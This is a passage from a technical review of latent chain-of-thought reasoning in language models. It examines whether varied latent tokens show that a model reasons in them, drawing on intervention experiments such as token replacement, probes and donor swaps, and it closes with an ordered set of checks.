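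The effect also depended on which latent token they removed, and in several cases it was largest in the middle of the trajectory. On CODI with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, they compared replacing a token with zeros to five other replacements, including the average for the step and various kinds of noise. The same steps had the largest effects each time, though weaker replacements changed fewer answers. Replacing one token probably understates how much a model depends on the whole trajectory, because the model can restore the lost information from the question when it recomputes the later tokens.

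Li, Bai and colleagues also made the models answer after one latent token, after two, and so on. On CommonsenseQA, most of the questions that a model ever solved were solved within the first few steps. On GSM8K, the number of solved questions often kept growing until the sixth step. They count a question as solved from the first step that gives the right answer, even if a later step gives a wrong one, so the count can never fall and lucky guesses inflate it. Guesses inflate it more for multiple-choice questions than for arithmetic, where they are rarely right.

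The training method also matters. Of the methods Cui and colleagues tested, only CoLaR, which trains latent tokens to match averages over groups of written tokens, depended heavily on its latent tokens on logic tasks. With Llama, noise lowered its accuracy on ProsQA from 98.2% to 60.9%. They also changed Coconut's training so that later stages still included examples from earlier ones. This raised its accuracy on arithmetic with GPT-2 from 34.1% to 41.1% and, together with a small change in supervision, reduced the bypass on ProsQA.

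Cui and colleagues attribute the bypass on ProsQA to its simple and repetitive structure, which makes shortcuts easy to learn. An experiment by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggests that the number of layers matters too. They trained models of different depths from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA and measured accuracy with and without latent tokens:

| | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
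|---|---|---|---|---|
| With latent tokens | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without latent tokens | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

Two layers are probably too few to follow several links of a puzzle in one pass, so the two-layer model has to send information around the loop. The 12-layer model can follow more links in a single pass and learned to ignore its latent tokens, but its accuracy was more than 30 points lower.

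## Whether varied states show that reasoning takes place

If latent tokens that look alike don't rule out reasoning, it is tempting to think that varied ones at least confirm it. The reverse argument has four steps:

1. The latent tokens differ from instance to instance.
2. So they carry information that the task requires.
3. So the model uses this information.
4. So the model reasons in its latent tokens.

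Step-by-step reasoning through the loop requires some variation, because latent tokens that are identical across questions carry no information about the question forward. But variation alone does not show that reasoning takes place, since each later step in the argument can fail even when the one before it holds.

### Variation without information about the task

Suppose someone replaced every latent token with random noise, drawn afresh for each instance. Such vectors are nearly perpendicular, so cross-sample and within-sample similarity would both be near zero, and spectral entropy would be near its maximum. By these measures, noise is more varied than the latent tokens of any model described so far. Yet the noise carries no information about the question. Accuracy might not reveal the problem either, since Mirage did almost as well with pure noise as with its own latent tokens.

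A deterministic model's latent tokens vary only because the instances do, but this variation doesn't show that the model is reasoning. A program could hash the text of each question and use the result to seed a random number generator that outputs a vector. The same question would always give the same vector, and different questions would give nearly perpendicular ones. Each vector would identify its question, so the mutual information between the two would be as high as possible. But a probe trained on some of the questions could not predict the answers to new ones, so the usable information about the answer would be zero.

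Real models don't scramble their inputs like this, but their latent tokens can vary with things that hardly matter. LVR's latent tokens changed more when an image's brightness and cropping changed than when an edit changed the answer.

### Graph tokens before and after collapse

Di Francesco and colleagues examined variation, content and use separately in a large set of experiments. They studied prompts rather than latent reasoning, so the vectors enter the model once, together with the question, and no loop feeds anything back. However, the inference from varied vectors to useful ones is the same in both cases.

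They studied G-Retriever, a system that answers questions about graphs (networks of labelled items and relations). An encoder condenses the graph into a vector, and a small network called the projector turns this vector into one input token for a language model, here Llama 2 7B with frozen weights. The model also receives the graph as a written list, followed by the question, so it could ignore the token without losing much.

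The table gives scores in percent on three benchmarks. ExplaGraphs has questions about whether an argument supports or counters a claim, SceneGraphs about objects in a scene, and WebQSP about facts in a large database.

| | ExplaGraphs | SceneGraphs | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between graph tokens | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| Own graph token | 85.56 | 81.35 | 70.33 |
| Mean token | 85.38 | 81.00 | 68.49 |
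| Token from another question | 84.30 | 80.15 | 69.41 |
| Zeros | 3.61 | 11.30 | 10.69 |
| Own token, no written graph | 66.43 | 30.20 | 41.34 |
| Trained with a constant token | 85.56 | 81.40 | 71.25 |

With other encoders and language models, the similarity ranged from 0.985 to 0.998. Replacing a token with the mean, or with one from another question, changed the score by no more than 2 points. Di Francesco and colleagues disregard effects that small because when they ran the same model twice on WebQSP, the score moved by 1.04 points and 63% of the generated texts changed.

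Zeroing the token, by contrast, lowered scores by 60 to 82 points. The graph tokens were 22 to 97 times as long as an ordinary word embedding, and shrinking them to that length did about as much damage as zeroing them. However, a constant token trained at the length of a word embedding also reached 85.56% on ExplaGraphs, and it failed when the researchers then doubled or halved its length. The model needed a vector like the one it had in training, whatever length that was. A large loss from zeroing therefore shows that the model depends on the token, but not that it depends on any information about the graph in the token.

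The researchers then tried to make the tokens more varied. They suspected two causes of the collapse. One was the sigmoid function in the projector, which squashes differences, so they replaced it with another function, GELU. The other was training the encoder only on answers, which gives it no reason to preserve differences between graphs. They instead trained the encoder separately to tell instances apart, and then froze it. The results on ExplaGraphs were:

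| Encoder | Projector | Similarity between graph tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers | Sigmoid | 0.997 | 85.56% |
| Trained on answers | GELU | 0.914 | 73.29% |
| Trained separately | Sigmoid | 0.992 | 84.48% |
| Trained separately | GELU | 0.323 | 57.76% |

The most varied tokens gave the lowest accuracy, slightly below the 58.8% that a model would get by always choosing the more common answer. Swapping these tokens between questions lowered accuracy further, to 51.08%, so the variation did affect the model's answers. But replacing them all with their mean gave 58.84%, so the variation evidently didn't help the model answer correctly.

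The single token had previously served as a general prompt that set the model up for the task, and apparently it no longer did this well. Adding a separate constant token for that purpose returned accuracy on ExplaGraphs to 85.74%, while the similarity between graph tokens fell to 0.099, so variety was not harmful in itself.

This two-token version also shows that low similarity reveals little about content. The encoder now received both the question and the graph, so its token could reflect either. To separate these influences, the researchers recomputed the token using another instance's graph but the same question. In one variant, they also withheld the graph items' labels from the encoder. The last two columns give the change in score in percentage points.

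| | Similarity | Score | Another graph, same question | Another question's token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplaGraphs | 0.099 | 85.74 | −1.44 | −0.54 |
| SceneGraphs | 0.133 | 72.50 | −5.30 | −3.40 |
| SceneGraphs, no item labels | 0.125 | 79.65 | +0.35 | −9.60 |

On ExplaGraphs, the tokens contained information about the graph that the model did not use. A probe ranked the matching graph at a median of 41st among 277 candidates, compared with 139th for a constant token. Yet giving the model another graph's token had no clear effect, even without the written graph.

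On SceneGraphs, the model did use the token's information about the graph, but it scored almost 9 points lower than with collapsed tokens. Without item labels, the model depended even more on its token, but no longer on the graph. The token instead reflected the question, which the probe could recover very accurately, and a guess at the answer based on the question alone. All three similarities are close to 0.1, so they could not have distinguished unused content, useful content and a guess.

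One set of collapsed tokens was also an exception. With Qwen2.5-3B as the language model, the tokens on ExplaGraphs had a similarity of 0.998, but replacing the graph behind them lowered performance by 4.51 points. This was one significant result among many comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, the model used differences that would seem negligible from the similarity score alone.

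### Reference latents that the model ignores

In latent reasoning itself, reference latents offer a direct way to test whether a model uses varied and informative tokens. Viveiros and colleagues gave ILVR, LVR, LanteRn and Monet the reference latents for VisCoT questions in place of their own latent tokens. They also tried four replacements with no information about the answer: latents made from a region of an unrelated image, noise, zeros, and no latent tokens at all. Accuracy, in percent, was as follows, with LanteRn and Monet before reinforcement learning:

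| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 76 |
| Reference latents | 63 | 77 | 79 | 77 |
| From an unrelated image | 64 | 73 | 78 | 75 |
| Noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 71 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 41 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

LVR's references are the most varied of the four, with a similarity of only 0.22 across instances, and they encode the part of the image that matters for the question. They raised LVR's accuracy from 73% to 77%, but removing the latent tokens raised it to 78%. The other three models gained one point from their references. Since good latent tokens hardly helped, poor ones can't fully explain the bypass.

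As with Mirage, testing only with zeros would have been misleading. Replacing Monet's latent tokens with zeros lowered its score by 35 points, but it scored slightly higher than usual with no latent tokens.

Viveiros and colleagues also tested six versions of the models on VisCoT, BLINK and V\*Bench. In each of the 18 combinations, at least one uninformative replacement for the model's own latent tokens did not significantly lower accuracy. Requiring a model to beat every replacement is a demanding standard, and the BLINK and V\*Bench samples had only 265 and 191 questions, so small benefits could have gone unnoticed. On the VisCoT sample of 3,000 questions, replacing ILVR's latent tokens with zeros lowered its accuracy significantly, by 2.9 points, but replacing them with latents from an unrelated image did not.

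The researchers suspected that the models did not use the references because the image already contained the same information. To test this, they retrained LanteRn on two tasks in which the references would help. In one, they masked the relevant region of each image but still made the reference latents from the original region. In the other, the input showed a Tetris-like shape and a rotated copy of it, and the model had to choose which of four options showed a third shape after the same rotation. They made the references for this task from a helper image that showed the third shape already rotated. The table gives accuracy in percent.

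| Latent tokens | Original images | Masked images | Rotation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference latents | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| Model's own | not reported | not reported | 33 |
| From an unrelated image | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Model trained with pause tokens | 79 | 59 | 34 |

Replacing the references made no difference on the original images, but it greatly reduced accuracy on the other two tasks. On the rotation puzzles, accuracy fell to around the 25% expected by chance. Current models can therefore use latent tokens when training encourages it.

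The degree of variation in LanteRn's references did not predict whether the model depended on them. Their similarity was 0.60 on VisCoT, where the model ignored them, and 0.90 on the rotation puzzles, where it depended on them.

The retrained models also show that using latent tokens is not the same as reasoning in them. The references for the masked images restored the missing region. On the rotation puzzles, the helper image already showed the rotated shape, so the model only had to find the option that matched it. Its 86% accuracy is good evidence that it read its latent tokens, but not that it can rotate a shape in them.

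The model seems to have been unable to generate useful latent tokens itself. Its accuracy was 33% with its own tokens and 30% with tokens from an unrelated helper image. With 400 test puzzles, each figure has a standard error of more than 2 points, so this difference could easily be chance. A version trained with pause tokens did just as well, at 34%.

### Similarity to the target is a different measure

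Developers often judge latent tokens by their similarity to the reference latents. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, tested whether a closer match brings higher accuracy. They trained five variants of LVR with the same 3-billion-parameter base model, training data and number of steps:

- LVR is the standard version.
- N-LVR adds noise to the reference latents that the model receives in training.
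- D-LVR drops the matching term after 1,500 of the 2,500 training steps.
- P-LVR-2 has two blocks of latent tokens, one for a wider region of the image and one for the relevant region itself.
- P-LVR-3 adds a block without targets between these two, with a small penalty for a lack of diversity.

The table shows each variant's accuracy on V\*Bench, and the change in percentage points when the researchers replaced its latent tokens.

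| | Similarity to target | Accuracy | Zeros | Swapped between questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 0.555 | 70.2% | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| N-LVR | 0.556 | 71.7% | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| D-LVR | 0.464 | 69.6% | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| P-LVR-2 | 0.777 | 57.1% | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| P-LVR-3 | 0.769 | 57.1% | +2.1 | +2.6 |

The correlation between similarity to the target and accuracy was −0.94, so the variants with the closest match did worst. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.987 to −0.611, obtained by simulating how each variant's accuracy might vary with a different sample of questions. The interval doesn't account for the choice of variants or for chance differences between training runs, and each variant was trained only once. They consider the sign of the correlation robust but its size uncertain, since it rests on only five variants.

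Those five points fall into two groups. LVR, N-LVR and D-LVR have a moderate match and an accuracy of about 70%, while the two P-LVR variants have a close match and an accuracy of 57.1%. Among the first three, the correlation is +0.73. That means little with three points, but it shows that the negative correlation across all five depends on the gap between the groups. P-LVR also differs from the others in the number of blocks, the targets and the number of latent tokens, any of which could have lowered its accuracy. The study therefore refutes the assumption that a closer match always means a better model, but does not establish that a closer match makes models worse.

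The intervention results are consistent with those of Viveiros and colleagues. No replacement, including noise at three strengths, changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points, or eight of the 191 questions. The researchers conclude that N-LVR is the only variant that is reliably more accurate with a question's own latent tokens than with those from other questions, but the 0.5-point difference amounts to one question.

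They also trained linear probes to predict the letter of the correct option. Accuracy was between 49% and 69% from the hidden state that produces the answer, and between 33% and 42% from the last latent token. They compare these figures with 25% for random guessing, but the correct answer was A in 71 of the 191 questions, so always choosing A would score 37%. The latent-token probe scored lower than that for every variant except N-LVR. This is consistent with latent tokens that contain no information about the answer. However, the letter is a poor target for a probe, because a latent token that encoded "the cup is red" would be useful even if it didn't reveal whether red was option A or option C.

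None of these figures measures variation between instances. Similarity to the target compares a latent token with its own target, whereas cross-sample similarity compares it with the latent tokens of other instances. A latent token that was the same for every instance could still match its targets fairly well. If the targets are unit vectors with an average similarity of s to one another, a constant vector pointing along their mean has an average similarity of √s to them.

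With s = 0.22, the figure for LVR's references in the study by Viveiros and colleagues, this gives 0.47. LVR's actual similarity to its references was 0.43 to 0.50, depending on the position, so by this measure its latent tokens did about as well as a single fixed vector would have. *Cosine Misleads* doesn't report how varied the latent tokens were, so the correlation of −0.94 is no evidence for or against varied latent tokens.

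### Diversity as a training goal

Some methods raise both diversity and accuracy. *MoLE* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places eight additional vectors between the question and the answer, and the model computes them in one pass. Four are "visual experts", each of which receives a different selection of image tokens and transforms them in its own way. The other four summarise the experts' outputs. Part of the loss penalises the experts for transforming the same image token similarly. MoLE's vectors were less alike than those of the other methods tested, and its average score over five benchmarks was 78.6, compared with 73.7 for ordinary training on the same data.

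It would be wrong to credit diversity with the whole gain of 4.9 points. Liu and colleagues retrained the model with different parts of the loss:

| Loss | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 76.0 |
| Answers and routing of image tokens | 76.9 |
| Answers and diversity | 77.1 |
| All three | 78.6 |

With nothing rewarding diversity, the model already scored 2.3 points higher than it did with ordinary training. The diversity term added 1.1 points on its own, or 1.7 points on top of the routing terms. These gains show that the term helped, but not that it helped by making the vectors less alike. The term also changes how the experts learn, and that change might have improved accuracy even if similarity had not fallen. One could separate the two explanations by varying the term's strength and checking whether accuracy changes with similarity, or by adding a different constraint of equal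 strength that leaves similarity unchanged.

Other methods give mixed results. P-LVR-3 had a diversity penalty but scored no better than P-LVR-2. AnchorSim improved accuracy by training the model to depend on its latent tokens, without encouraging variety. *When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no correlation between the entropy of hidden states and correct answers (r = −0.06) in an ordinary language model without latent tokens.

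MoLE's better evidence comes from two other experiments. During the first stage of training, the answer could draw on the image only through the eight vectors. A model trained this way throughout still scored 69.0, so its vectors must have carried a good deal of information about the image. In the finished model, which could again use the image directly, blocking access to the vectors lowered the score by 9.2 points. This shows that the model depended on the vectors but, as with the graph tokens, a model can depend on a vector without using its instance-specific part. Swapping the vectors between questions would test whether MoLE uses that part.

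MoLE's diversity is also among the vectors of one instance, so a model that produced the same varied sequence of vectors for every question would have it too. A penalty on cross-sample similarity would rule out a fixed sequence, but a model could avoid the penalty without doing anything useful. For example, it could add a component that varies with question length, in a direction that the later layers ignore.

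Once developers train for a statistic, it becomes less useful as a test. Suppose low similarity normally occurs in 80% of models that use their latent tokens and in 20% of those that don't. Observing low similarity then multiplies the odds that a model uses its latent tokens by four. If training penalises similarity, nearly all models of both kinds will show low similarity, and observing it will leave the odds almost unchanged. The same applies to the match with reference latents, which developers use both as a loss and as a measure of quality.

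### Checks in order

A sensible set of checks begins with what is cheap to measure and works towards what bears on reasoning.

1. **Measure the variation against a baseline.** The reference latents or other hidden states from the same layer can supply one. High similarity is a reason for suspicion, but not a reason to stop.
2. **Probe for something the solution requires.** An intermediate value is a better choice than the letter of the answer. The probe should beat the most common label and a probe that sees only the question, and it should fail on randomly assigned labels.
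3. **Replace the content and keep the positions.** The mean latent token at each position and the latent tokens of another instance are both suitable. *CALR* also counts how many individual answers stay the same, whether or not they are correct, which can reveal effects that cancel out in the accuracy.
4. **Train a control with constant tokens.** If it does as well, the content of the latent tokens is not responsible for the model's accuracy.
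5. **Change an intermediate value and predict the new answer.** This is the only one of the five that tests whether the model carries out a further step on what its latent tokens contain.

Shen and colleagues applied the second check to CODI by passing its latent tokens through the output layer and comparing the output with the written solutions. For problems with up to three steps, they recovered more than 75% of the intermediate results. But they included only problems that CODI had answered correctly, and they did not test whether its answers depended on those intermediate results.

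The fifth check is easy to carry out on written reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes replacing an intermediate result in a written multiplication with a random number, after which the final result often changed as expected. Researchers can't write a new number directly into a latent token, so they have to take the new value from another problem, called the donor.

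The choice of donor is crucial, as an example from *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) shows. In the original problem, the intermediate value is 2 and the next step adds three, so the answer is 5. In the donor problem, the intermediate value is 12 and the final answer is 11. After the state that should hold the intermediate value has been swapped in from the donor, each possible answer has a different meaning:

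| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 5 | The model did not use the swapped state |
| 11 | The model copied the donor's final answer |
| 15 | The model added three to the donor's intermediate value |
| Anything else | The swap disrupted the model |

An answer of 15 is wrong for both problems, and the model is unlikely to produce it unless it applies the original problem's second step to the donor's first result. In 384 trials with a 9-billion-parameter multimodal model, the swap changed 13 answers, but the model never gave the predicted one. The model therefore did not use the swapped states as the hypothesis predicted, though it might have stored the value in other layers or positions.

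Other swaps had large effects but could not distinguish between copying and calculating. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports swaps between pairs of problems in which the model combines an intermediate value with a last input to get the answer. Each pair had the same last input but different intermediate values, so copying the donor's answer would give the same result as calculating from the donor's intermediate value. Swapping the state at the start marker changed the answer to the donor's in 90.1% of cases. The figure was 80.1% at the first latent token and 71.5% at the second, and the effect had disappeared by the sixth.

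These figures show that the early states matter a great deal, but they don't show whether those states contain an intermediate value or the final answer. Because the last input was the same, either would lead the model to the donor's answer. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* describes a shift towards the donor's answer that is ambiguous in the same way, since whole latent trajectories can include the final answer as well as the steps towards it.

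Pairs with different last inputs would remove the ambiguity. Replacing only the latent token that holds the intermediate value, and letting the model recompute the later ones, would also help because the next step could then use the new value. Li and colleagues did this with Coconut and CODI. If several latent tokens hold copies of the value, researchers would need to replace them together. A useful control is a donor with the same intermediate value but otherwise different content. If the answer changes, something other than the value is affecting it.
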